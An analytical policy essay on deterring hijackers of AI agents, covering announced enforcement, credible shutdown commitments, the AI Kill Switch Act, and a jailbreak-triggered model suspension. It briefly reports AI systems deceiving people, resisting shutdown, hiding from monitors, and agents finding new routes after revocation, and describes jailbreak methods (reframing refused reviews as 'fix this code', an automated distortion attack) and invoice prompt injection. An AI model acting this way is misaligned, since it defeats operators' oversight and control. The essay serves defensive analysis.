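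The data cover radar controls on three highways in the province of East Flanders between 2000 and 2003, with about 6.5 million passing vehicles. The police announced some of the controls in newspapers, on the radio and online, naming a section of highway and a six-hour period. They did not give the side of the road, the radar's exact position, or how long it would run. They generally hid the machine so drivers could not slow down beside it and then speed up again.

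On the two main highways, drivers had a 20 to 24 per cent chance of passing a working radar when there was an announcement, compared with less than 2 per cent at other times. Announcements reduced the share of drivers speeding by 2 to 19 per cent, depending on the road and the statistical model. In models that adjust for traffic, season and day of the week, the range is about 2 to 16 per cent, and the estimate for the smallest of the three roads is too imprecise to distinguish from no effect.

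This is fairly good evidence that announcing enforcement can deter people. The police fixed the schedule at least a month ahead and rotated it among the roads, so they were not picking days when drivers would have slowed down anyway. But the effect is modest for such a large rise in the risk. Some drivers presumably never heard the announcements, and even a 24 per cent chance left most speeders unpunished. Speeding was also uncommon to begin with, at 3 to 5 per cent of drivers.

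Applying these results to hijackers is an inference, and its weakest part is the assumption that hijackers won't switch to another target. A Belgian driver who wanted to avoid the radar would have had to travel at another time or take country roads with traffic lights and lower speed limits. Eeckhout and colleagues calculate that slowing down by 20 kilometres an hour along a whole section would add only about three minutes to the trip, so avoiding the radar was hardly worth the trouble. For a hijacker, trying another company's agent may take no longer than changing the address on an email.

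The Belgian police enforced more heavily in the places where they announced enforcement. *How Bayesian Persuasion can Help Reduce Illegal Parking* (Hernández and Neeman, 2017) argues that announcements can sometimes increase deterrence without any extra enforcement, but only if offenders are unsure how much enforcement there is.

In one example, a city has parking wardens out on a third of days, and drivers park illegally whenever they think the chance of wardens is below two-fifths. If the city says nothing, drivers put the chance at one-third and always park illegally. If it truthfully announces each day whether wardens are out, it deters drivers on the days when they are. It can deter them on more days with a vaguer rule that drivers know about, under which it issues a warning on every day with wardens and on half of the days without. A warning then means an even chance of wardens, which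 is enough to deter drivers, and the city issues one on two days out of three.

A company might do the same if the staff who review its agents' alerts are on duty only some of the time. This would work only if attackers had no easier way to find out whether reviewers are on duty. An attacker who can send a harmless test invoice and time the reply may not need to rely on the company's warnings.

### Attackers who misjudge the risk

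Whether an announcement raises or lowers an attacker's estimate depends on what he believed before, and people's beliefs about enforcement are often badly wrong. *Optimal law enforcement with sophisticated and naïve offenders* (Buechel, Feess and Muehlheusser, 2020) cites a survey in which people guessed that the police make an arrest in 38 per cent of burglaries and 52 per cent of murders. The true figures were 14 and 90 per cent. Publishing the true figures might therefore deter some murderers but encourage some burglars.

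Buechel and colleagues distinguish sophisticated offenders, who always know how much effort the authorities are making, from naïve ones, who go by a fixed impression unless the authorities reveal the truth. In the basic model, the authorities should either make a large effort and publicise it, or make a small one and keep it quiet, relying on naïve offenders to overestimate it. Frankfurt's transport authority publicised its effort, announcing that it was increasing its ticket inspectors by 52 per cent.

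They then add that publicity may make detection less effective, because offenders learn to avoid it. This is the same trade-off as in the invoice example, where publishing the trigger lowered the true chance of a response. If every offender is sophisticated, publicity can only do harm, since they already know the risk and publicity makes them harder to catch. It can help only when enough naïve offenders would otherwise underestimate the authorities.

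An operator would therefore want to know who is attacking its agents. The thieves who spent five months gaining access to Binance were probably close to the sophisticated type, and would have learned little from a notice about monitoring. Someone who copies a prompt injection from an online forum may not know whether the company monitors its agents at all. The model can't be used to estimate how many attackers there are of each type, and nobody seems to have measured how likely either type thinks detection is.

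The policy of making little effort and keeping quiet looks especially risky for AI agents, because it relies on attackers not knowing how little effort is being made. Attackers who can make many attempts easily, or share their results, may soon find out.

Uncertainty may also affect people's choices. If people dislike unknown odds, an operator should keep its odds secret to deter attackers. *Ambiguity & Enforcement* (Calford and DeAngelo, 2020) tested this idea in a laboratory with 182 paid participants. One player, acting as an officer, divided monitoring between two roads and could reveal either the amount on each road or only the total. The other, acting as a driver, then chose to speed on one of the roads or take a safe option. The instructions called the players supervisors and workers so that their feelings about breaking the law would not affect the results.

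When officers earned more by preventing speeding, they revealed the amounts of monitoring in 74 per cent of rounds. This helped them, because drivers chose the safe option more often when they could see the monitoring. In other rounds, officers earned money by catching speeders, so they wanted drivers to take the risk. Revealing the amounts helped in these rounds too, because drivers then chose the safe option less often.

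These results are consistent because drivers responded much more sharply to odds they could see. Secrecy led more of them to speed when monitoring was heavy enough to make speeding a bad bet, but made them more cautious when monitoring was light. An operator would therefore do better to publish its odds if its monitoring is strong and keep them secret if it is weak. Buechel and colleagues reach roughly the same conclusion.

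The experiment differs from a real attack in several ways. Participants earned about $25 each and risked nothing outside the laboratory. Even when officers hid the split between the roads, drivers knew the total amount of monitoring and could not learn the split before choosing. A hijacker usually knows neither the total nor the split at the start, but may be able to learn a lot by testing the agent.

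## Whether attackers believe the threat

A company that shuts down a hijacked agent also hurts itself. If the agent pays invoices, suppliers go unpaid until staff catch up by hand, and if it serves customers, the company loses sales while the agent is off. An attacker who knows this may expect the company to hesitate before shutting the agent down, however good its monitoring is.

In the earlier example, the attacker broke even when he put the chance of a response at about 88 per cent. That figure is the chance that the company notices the attack multiplied by the chance that it then acts. If the company notices 95 per cent of attacks but he thinks it will act on only three-quarters of those, he still expects a profit of about $18,000. To deter him, the company would have to convince him that it acts on about 93 per cent of the attacks it notices.

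The company may have good reason to hesitate, because it can't be sure that an alarm is real. Suppose a prompt shutdown saves it $98,000 in a real attack, but a day without the agent costs $50,000. Shutting down is then worthwhile only if the company thinks the alarm is more likely than not to be real. OpenAI's staff faced a similar choice in June 2026, when they let a test continue after an alarm about agents scanning the network.

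### Schelling on commitment

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the standard account of what makes threats believable in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He wrote mainly about bargaining and nuclear strategy, so applying his ideas to AI agents is an inference. Schelling distinguished threats from warnings, in which someone says he will do what he would want to do anyway. Someone who makes a threat says he will do something he would rather avoid when the time comes, so only a threat needs special effort to make it believable.

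By this definition, a company that says it will revoke stolen payment tokens is usually giving a warning, because it loses little by cancelling them and would be foolish not to. A retailer that says it will shut down its ordering agent on the busiest shopping day of the year is making a threat, because it would lose sales by doing so. Credibility is therefore mostly a problem for shutdown policies, and an operator can avoid much of it by announcing a response that would disrupt its own business less.

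Schelling argued that people can make a threat believable, even one they would rather not carry out, by giving up the freedom to back down and letting the opponent see that they have. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he recalls the Greek commander Xenophon, whose soldiers had an almost impassable ravine behind them as the enemy approached. Xenophon welcomed the ravine because soldiers who could not retreat would have to fight.

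An operator can similarly arrange its response so that no manager can call it off during an attack. But the arrangement can only deter attackers who know about it, which is a good argument for publishing at least part of a response policy.

Schelling also described how an opponent can weaken a commitment in small steps. A child whose parents forbid him to go into the water may start by sitting on the bank with his feet in it, then stand up, then wade deeper, without ever doing anything that seems worth a punishment. A hijacker could similarly have the invoice agent make a series of false payments, each too small to justify a shutdown. Schelling's remedy was to divide a large threat into smaller ones. The company might block payments to new suppliers after the first doubtful payment and stop the agent only if doubtful payments continue. An attacker can easily believe the company would take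 the first step, because it would disrupt the business so little.

### What would make a shutdown believable

Automating a response makes the threat more credible because nobody can hesitate to carry it out. When GitHub finds a leaked PyPI token, PyPI revokes it automatically, without anyone considering whether this will annoy the owner. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, recommends automatic "circuit-breakers" for accidents in which AI systems escape human control. He compares them to the mechanisms that halt trading on stock markets and shut down nuclear reactors. Operators install them in advance and design them to reset quickly. The quick reset also helps credibility, since a company that loses ten minutes to each false alarm is more likely to leave the circuit-breaker on than one that loses a day.

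Gruetzemacher does not recommend relying on circuit-breakers when an AI system is deliberately resisting control, because an intelligent adversary adapts to them. In those cases he prefers a planned series of escalating measures that people authorise. A human hijacker adapts too, so an operator probably needs staff who can go beyond the automatic response.

Backup arrangements work by reducing the harm a shutdown causes. Gruetzemacher argues that officials are more likely to authorise an emergency shutdown if they know that its harm will be manageable. He is discussing measures as drastic as cutting off power or communications, but the same reasoning applies to one company. If clerks can pay urgent invoices by hand, so that a day without the agent costs $5,000 instead of $50,000, the company should stop the agent whenever it thinks an alarm has more than about a 5 per cent chance of being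 real. It can also tell the public about the clerks without revealing how it detects attacks. The backup must differ from the agent it replaces, because a second copy that reads the same mailbox may follow the instructions in the same poisoned invoice.

A visible record of past responses can also persuade attackers. Game theorists have studied this through the example of a chain store that faces a possible competitor in each of 20 towns in turn. The store could start a price war against each new competitor, but a price war costs more than sharing the market. Reinhard Selten showed in 1978 that a threat to fight should then fail to deter competitors in any town. The store has no reason to fight in the last town, since there are no later competitors to deter, so it has no reason to fight in the one before, and so on back to the first. David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that this result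 changes if competitors think there is even a small chance that the store is the sort that always fights. The store then gains by fighting early to keep them unsure.

For an operator that expects many attacks, shutting down an agent over a small theft may be worthwhile even if it costs more than the theft, provided later attackers hear about it. Even a shutdown over a false alarm, if the operator admits to it, shows that the operator will bear the cost. But an honest record can also encourage attackers. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident includes a two-week pause in some of its training, which suggests that it will accept expensive interruptions, but it also includes an alarm that staff overrode, which may suggest the opposite.

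An operator can also use contracts to make delay expensive. It might promise customers a large payment if it fails to revoke an agent's access within an hour of a confirmed hijacking, or accept insurance that is void if it misses that deadline. Legislators could impose a similar duty on all operators.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would direct the Department of Homeland Security to require large AI companies to be able to stop a system from running, end users' access to it, and shut it down altogether. The companies would also have to be able to suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk of serious incidents or break the law or the terms of service. When writing the rules, the department would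 also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving work to a backup or an earlier version.

The bill covers companies that offer an AI system to others and, together with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Developing the system must also have taken computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The department would update these definitions every year. The bill would not cover the company with the invoice agent, because it uses the agent only for its own accounts, but it might cover the developer of the underlying model.

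After a "covered incident", the department could order a company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. It would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. Fines could reach $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions and $2 million a day for other violations.

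The definition of a covered incident mostly concerns the AI's own behaviour. It includes interfering with a lawful shutdown, hiding actions from a monitor, and pursuing a goal that the developer or operator did not intend. It also includes unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage. The bill does not mention hijacking, but its wording could cover some cases. A hijacked agent that pays a thief is arguably pursuing a goal its operator did not intend. If the thief instead copies the agent's token and makes the payments himself, the bill probably wouldn't apply, because the AI has done nothing.

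The bill also excludes anything that happens during structured testing. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The bill might therefore not have covered the incident its sponsors cite as a reason for it.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*, lists 12 cosponsors, two of them Republicans, and no recorded votes. House Democrats elected Lieu as their caucus chair on 18 November, and he wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends in early January. If it doesn't, he will have to introduce it again.

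Other attempts have not become law either. Giella (2026) reports in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that in September the Senate blocked a bill by Republican John Kennedy that would have required an emergency shutdown mechanism. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates has argued that legislators should require monitoring instead, because AI systems can't yet seize computers and resist being turned off. Another bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, may be more relevant to hijacking. It would direct the US standards body NIST to develop standards for tracking agents, verifying who built and operates them, and letting people grant and revoke their access.

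### Whether a legal power would deter hijackers

If the AI Kill Switch Act passed, attackers would know that the largest developers had to be able to cut off individual users. That might deter a few people who doubt that developers can do this, but most attackers probably assume that a developer can close an account. A requirement to have this ability also would not commit developers to using it.

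The emergency power is discretionary. The department "may" issue an order, and only after deciding that an incident has occurred. A company would have 15 days to report an incident, but the Binance theft was over in less than four hours. Thieves who act that quickly have little reason to worry about a cabinet secretary's decision. Officials might also be slower than the company to shut down a system that hospitals or banks rely on.

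A legal duty to revoke an agent's credentials within minutes of a defined trigger would come closer to a commitment in Schelling's sense. But it would also force operators to act on false alarms, and attackers could read the definition of the trigger if it were written into the law.

The Act could still add some credibility indirectly. If its rules led developers to build backups and milder controls, shutdown would become less disruptive. A company could also cite a government order when customers complained about losing service. The government has shown that it will act even without the new power. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. But these benefits seem small for ordinary hijacking, and the bill's main purpose is to address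 AI systems that are dangerous in themselves.

### Detailed in private and vague in public

The research agenda *AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, proposes that the US government first write a detailed internal policy and then derive a less specific public one from it. The internal policy would help officials match their response to the hostile act, such as stealing a model's weights, sabotaging infrastructure, attacking a supplier or coercing a company's staff. The public policy would make clear that such acts have consequences while leaving the exact response open.

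The agenda gives several reasons for this vagueness. A government that commits too rigidly may have to escalate a conflict when it would rather not, or may face a case that fits none of its categories. It may also need room to act when the accused state denies responsibility. And if it names particular AI assets as vital, it may draw attention to how valuable and vulnerable they are.

A vague statement also avoids implying that anything short of a stated line is safe. In January 1950 the US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, described an American defensive perimeter in Asia that left out South Korea. North Korea invaded in June. Critics blamed the speech, although historians disagree about whether it made any difference. A company that promises to stop its agent after any false payment above $10,000 may imply that it will tolerate smaller ones. If an obvious mistake causes a payment above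 that limit, the company also has to either stop the agent or publicly break its promise.

Any company can promise to "take appropriate action", including one that has no monitoring at all, so an attacker learns very little from the promise. Nobody can tell whether the company has broken its word, so its reputation isn't at stake. Governments can be vaguer because other states already know roughly what they can do. The United States doesn't have to explain that it can impose sanctions, but an attacker may not know whether a medium-sized company can revoke a token overnight.

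A company would probably do best to announce exactly how it responds to a hijacking without revealing what triggers the response. For example, it could say that it revokes a hijacked agent's credentials automatically, without waiting for a manager. To make the claim believable, it could hire an outside auditor to attack the agent without warning and publish only whether the response worked. Similarly, under the *AI Kill Switch Act*, the department would publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, but the nonpublic information that companies submitted would be exempt from freedom of information laws.

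### Which attackers might listen

Opportunists may be the easiest attackers to deter, if the announcement reaches them. A clerk tempted to misuse an invoice agent could lose his job, and his employer knows who he is. Someone trying a jailbreak he found online may not want to lose his account. Neither is likely to have read a security policy on the company's website, so the company would do better to put the message where people use the agent. Automated programs that try every leaked key won't read the message, but the people who run them might.

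Organised criminals are more likely to study their targets. They want a profit, so a believable threat to cut an attack short could change their plans, even if they only switch to another company. They also have reason to test whether a victim means what it says, much as they do with organisations that announce they will never pay a ransom. The prospect of prison probably matters less to criminals who live where the police will not arrest them.

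States can be harder to deter because they may want something other than money. An intelligence service may accept years of failed attempts to get a customer database, and it doesn't go bankrupt if an operation loses money. But states also have embassies, trade and reputations that other governments can threaten. Such threats work less well against North Korea, which is already under heavy sanctions and has relatively little to lose from new ones. Its hackers also steal for money, so limiting what they can take from each attack may deter them more than threatening their government.

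### Attackers nobody can identify

A threat of punishment is believable only to the extent that the defender can identify the attacker. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, point out that satellites and nuclear forensics leave a nuclear attacker little hope of remaining anonymous. They worry that AI will make other attacks, including sophisticated cyberattacks, harder to trace and will help attackers spread disinformation about who was responsible. *AI Security Priorities* is more optimistic about cyberattacks, saying that the US government usually works out who carried out a major one but finds it harder to prove this in public. North Korea's denial of the Binance theft shows how a state can exploit that difficulty.

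Shutdown, revocation and containment have an advantage here because the operator can use them without knowing who the attacker is. An attacker who is sure nobody will identify him can still expect the attack to fail.

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020), a theoretical paper by Sandeep Baliga, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Alexander Wolitzky, analyses some less obvious effects of uncertainty about the culprit when deterrence relies on punishment. The paper was prompted by cyberwarfare. In its model, several potential attackers face one defender, who sees unreliable evidence about who attacked and wants to retaliate only against the guilty.

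They find that one attacker's aggression can embolden the others. Suppose two clerks, Anna and Ben, share a login to the invoice agent. One of them steals through it, and the logs point to the right person 80 per cent of the time. The company will dismiss someone only if it is at least 75 per cent sure. If it considers both equally likely to steal and the logs point to Ben, it is 80 per cent sure he did it and dismisses him. But if it considers Anna three times as likely to steal, it is only 57 per cent sure after seeing the same logs, and Ben keeps his job. Stealing is therefore safer for Ben when the company is more suspicious of Anna. Similarly, a hacking group may feel safer when a more notorious group is active.

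Better evidence does not always strengthen deterrence. In the model, reducing false alarms helps, but detecting more attacks that are hard to attribute, or insisting on too much certainty, can backfire. Suppose the company again considers Anna and Ben equally likely to steal, and the logs point to Ben. It now orders a forensic examination, which proves his guilt in half of such cases and leaves the company only 60 per cent sure in the rest. The company no longer dismisses Ben when he is innocent. But when he is guilty and the logs point to him, he now escapes more than a third of the time, whereas before he never did.

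Baliga and his co-authors also find that the defender deters attacks better if it can commit in advance. But it should not always promise more retaliation after every kind of evidence, because someone who expects to be blamed whether or not he attacks has less reason to hold back. Applying this to companies and their agents is again an inference, but it adds a reason to give every employee and agent a separate login, so that the company can punish misuse with more confidence.

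### AI systems as attackers

An AI system might itself be the attacker, acting on aims that nobody gave it. Gruetzemacher argues that preparing for such cases would help deter them. If people have believable plans for containing a hostile AI, and society can withstand the disruption, the AI will face more uncertainty in planning to take control and may judge the attempt less likely to succeed. It might also struggle to stay hidden for long. If monitors have an independent 1 per cent chance of noticing the system each hour, they have a 38 per cent chance of noticing it within two days and a better than 99.9 per cent chance within a month. A system that expected to be discovered would have to consider how people would respond.

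Generous and colleagues doubt that deterrence would work against a powerful AI outside human control. Deterrence depends on an adversary that can perceive a threat, weigh the consequences and change its behaviour to avoid punishment. They think such an AI is unlikely to share a human adversary's incentives, and that sanctions, legal liability and even force might have little effect once it could copy itself and obtain its own computing power.

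This objection is more convincing for punishment than for shutdown. An AI that doesn't fear prison can still take into account that it can't achieve much after someone turns it off. But a believable threat of shutdown could just as well lead it to hide more carefully, make copies of itself or disable the switch. Gruetzemacher himself cites experiments in which AI systems deceived people and resisted shutdown. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also found new routes after OpenAI revoked their credentials and rebuilt its server, though this didn't test deterrence, because nobody had threatened them.

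Publishing a response policy carries an extra risk when the attacker is an AI system, because the system may have learned the policy in training, whereas a human hijacker would have to look it up. Generous and colleagues note that developers already train AI systems on public discussions of how to detect and counter malicious AI, which they compare to handing an enemy one's war plans.

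## Attackers who want the response to happen

Some attackers want to harm the company that runs an agent, not to steal the agent's money or data. A shutdown harms the company, so if it has announced exactly what makes it stop its agent, these attackers only have to cause that to happen.

### From locked accounts to stopped agents

Websites had this problem long before AI agents existed. Many of them lock an account after several failed logins, to stop criminals from guessing the password. But a website usually can't tell who typed the wrong passwords, so anyone who knows a customer's user name can lock her out. If five failures lock an account for half an hour, a simple program can keep her out for a whole day with 240 wrong guesses. Benny Pinkas and Tomas Sander pointed out in a 2002 paper on password guessing that if an online auction displays the leading bidder's user name, a rival can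 lock the leader's account in the final minutes and win.

Pinkas and Sander suggested making each password guess take more work instead. The site would set a small puzzle that people could solve but programs couldn't, and would rarely show it to customers who logged in from a computer it recognised. AI can now solve many such puzzles, but the principle still holds that a good response burdens the attacker more than the account's owner.

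Applying this to AI agents is an inference. Suppose the company with the invoice agent announces that it stops the agent for a day whenever it finds hidden instructions in an invoice. A saboteur can trigger the shutdown by emailing an invoice with clumsy instructions, even if the agent doesn't obey them. Good detection helps him, because he wants the company to notice. From the published 90 per cent detection rate that kept a thief away in the earlier example, a saboteur would learn that nine out of ten of his emails will work.

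Suppose each email takes $100 worth of the attacker's time, and a day without the agent costs the company $50,000, as before. The company then loses $500 for every dollar he spends. If he sends one email a week, he spends $5,200 a year and the company loses $2.6 million. If clerks could pay urgent invoices by hand, a lost day would cost the company $5,000, but it would still lose $50 for every dollar he spends.

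False alarms also help thieves. In the earlier example, a shutdown was worthwhile only if the alarm was more likely than not to be real. If a saboteur sends one convincing fake for every real attack, the company loses more by responding to every alarm than by ignoring them all. It will probably then loosen the rule or switch it off, and a thief might send fakes to make that happen. With the clerks in place, shutting down would remain worthwhile with up to 18 fakes for each real attack.

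An extortionist could threaten to keep the agent offline until the company pays him, and the company's own announcement may make his threat credible. If no manager can cancel a shutdown, thieves have more reason to believe it will happen, but so does a company that receives his demand. Extortionists have made money from much weaker threats. In 2016 the internet company Cloudflare reported that people calling themselves the Armada Collective had collected more than $100,000 by threatening to flood websites with traffic, apparently without attacking anyone.

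Keeping the trigger secret would make sabotage less certain to work, though an attacker can guess that an obvious attack will set off most alarms. There seems to be no documented case of anyone sabotaging an AI agent this way, so it is hard to say how much an operator should worry about it.

### What it costs to jailbreak a model

A saboteur would get much more for his money from a rule that shut down a whole model. Suppose a developer promised to withdraw any model that was jailbroken. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI measured what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. If the developers of Grok and Gemini had made this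 promise, anyone with $300 could have got either model withdrawn for all users.

A model that resists attacks in one set of tests can still be vulnerable to other attackers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) mention a universal jailbreak (one that works on a wide variety of harmful requests) that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

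Jailbreaks may also become easier to find. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute developed an automated method that needs only a model's replies. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), explains how it works. An attacker learns nothing from a model that refuses every request, because he can't see how close he came. The method therefore distorts the harmful requests until some get through. It then improves the attack text to raise the share that succeeds while gradually removing the distortion, until the jailbreak works on undistorted requests. In April the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. CNAS considers every model vulnerable in principle, so a developer that withdrew a model after any jailbreak might rarely have one on sale.

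### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government responded to a reported jailbreak by forcing a model offline. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, both built on the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners and released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards. These included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block harmful-looking requests. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests as well.

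Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around some of this. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read their report, describes the method in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. When Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues, they asked it to "fix this code" instead. They then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that tested the repairs. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

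Amazon told Anthropic about the finding promptly, but according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), the government heard about it almost by accident. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up on a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

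At 1 p.m. on 12 June, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same things. At 5:21 p.m. it received an export-control order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own staff, from using either model without a licence, even inside the United States. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. They were offline by about 10 p.m., less than four days after Fable 5's public release.

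On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). By then a customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the order. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July.

Anthropic had meanwhile tested whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything new. Less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

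### The government's account

Officials say the dispute is as much about Anthropic's conduct as about the jailbreak. In Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), White House adviser David Sacks says the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Other officials complained that the company had not honoured a recent executive order on AI and cybersecurity. The government had told Anthropic that this release would be the order's first test, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Sources close to Anthropic say the company never refused to fix anything and that officials gave it no details of the threat.

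In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision, and said the law did not require them to for this kind of letter.

Anthropic has the better evidence on the technical question. Moussouris thinks the researchers' requests were ordinary defensive work. Alex Stamos, a security expert who spoke to technical staff involved, told Axios that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and chose to show Moussouris the report, and the evaluation Kessler mentioned isn't public. Officials also had to decide within about a day, without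 knowing whether a better version of the jailbreak would follow.

This case shows only that a small finding can set off a large response, not that attackers exploit announced policies. The people who reported the jailbreak were researchers, not saboteurs, and their employer had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. The government also had not announced beforehand that it would respond this way. Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or use.

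The government's powers are better known now. Kessler told the committee that companies know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the process in the executive order. A rival or a hostile state might conclude that it can get a competitor's best model taken off the market by reporting a jailbreak. But the report would probably have to come from someone credible. Jassy was already on the phone to the White House, whereas an anonymous email might have achieved nothing.

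### Making the response proportionate

An operator can protect itself from saboteurs by ensuring that a cheap trigger causes only a small disruption. If the company found hidden instructions in an invoice, it could set that invoice aside for a clerk, at a cost of perhaps $50. It would stop the agent for the day only if the agent had begun to obey an attacker. A saboteur would then have to hijack the agent to stop it. If that costs him $5,000, the figure used earlier for preparing an attack, the company loses $10 instead of $500 for each dollar he spends.

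Responding in stages can give a thief more time, so the first stages should block whatever he most wants. If he wants the company to pay him, holding payments to new suppliers for a day hurts him almost as much as a shutdown would, and staff can release the money if the alarm is false.

CNAS recommends the same approach for jailbroken models. It wants CAISI (the Commerce Department's AI testing centre) and the National Security Agency to run a permanent process for handling jailbreak reports. They would reproduce each jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and judge how serious it is. The mildest response would be to patch that one jailbreak. For stronger responses, a developer could repair its safeguards more generally, restrict access to people who have proved their identity, or cut off the public altogether. The government could also help likely victims strengthen their defences.

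Trying to reproduce a claimed jailbreak would show whether the claim is a bluff, and testing other models would show whether a shutdown would deny attackers anything they couldn't get elsewhere. The June order concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic could comply only by cutting off Americans too. Identity checks might have made the order far less disruptive. An operator that hasn't built smaller responses in advance may have no option but to shut down.

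### Anthropic's severity scale

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add the scores to get a provisional level. CNAS had proposed four axes that overlap a good deal with these on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline.

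| What assessors judge | Anthropic's axis | CNAS's axis |
|---|---|---|
| How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond what they can already do | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many tasks or targets it works on | Breadth of capability gain | Universality |
| How little effort and skill it takes to turn it into an attack | Ease of weaponization | Partly covered by diffusion |
| How easily other people can obtain it | Discoverability | Diffusion |
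| Whether it works for one reply, a conversation or a long task by an agent | None | Depth |

Anthropic's draft leaves out depth, which seems a serious omission for agents. A jailbreak that gets one forbidden answer out of a model is less dangerous than one that keeps working while an agent spends hours inside a company's network. Anthropic's assessors could perhaps account for this under capability gain, but they would have to remember to do so.

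Capability gain matters most in Anthropic's scheme. If it is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a dangerous flaw in widely used software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell would have been serious before any other tool could find the flaw, but it would be CJS-0 today because every security scanner detects it.

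Assessors can raise the provisional level but not lower it, which prevents a developer from scoring a jailbreak as critical and then finding reasons to downgrade it. They might raise the level if a narrow jailbreak has exposed a new critical flaw in common software, if the developer has no quick fix, or if attackers could combine the jailbreak with others.

It doesn't prevent a developer from giving low scores in the first place. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who support the scale, point out that AI companies grade reports about their own models and have reason to understate them because successful jailbreaks are embarrassing. Anthropic's scale also suits its side of the June dispute. If other models could do everything in the Amazon report, the capability gain was zero and the finding that took Fable 5 offline was merely informational. That may well be right, but someone other than the developer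 should check it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose appeals to an independent expert and, later, an outside organisation that would grade reports for the whole industry.

For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and it has opened a reporting programme on HackerOne. Anthropic sensibly doesn't commit to withdrawing a model, and because it waits for confirmation, a saboteur can't trigger even a preliminary mitigation with an invented report.

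### Gaming a published scale

A saboteur can manipulate some of the scores. A jailbreak he keeps to himself may score nothing for discoverability, but he can raise that score to the maximum by posting it online. He can also refine the jailbreak until it works on the first try. Everything he adds counts, because assessors can't lower the total afterwards. But he can't get around the rule on capability gain, which keeps a jailbreak at CJS-0 if it does nothing that a free tool can't do, however many people read about it. Publishing this rule should discourage some false alarms, because anyone who looks it up can see that a trivial jailbreak won't provoke much of a response. It might also persuade a determined saboteur to look for a serious jailbreak, which would take him more work.

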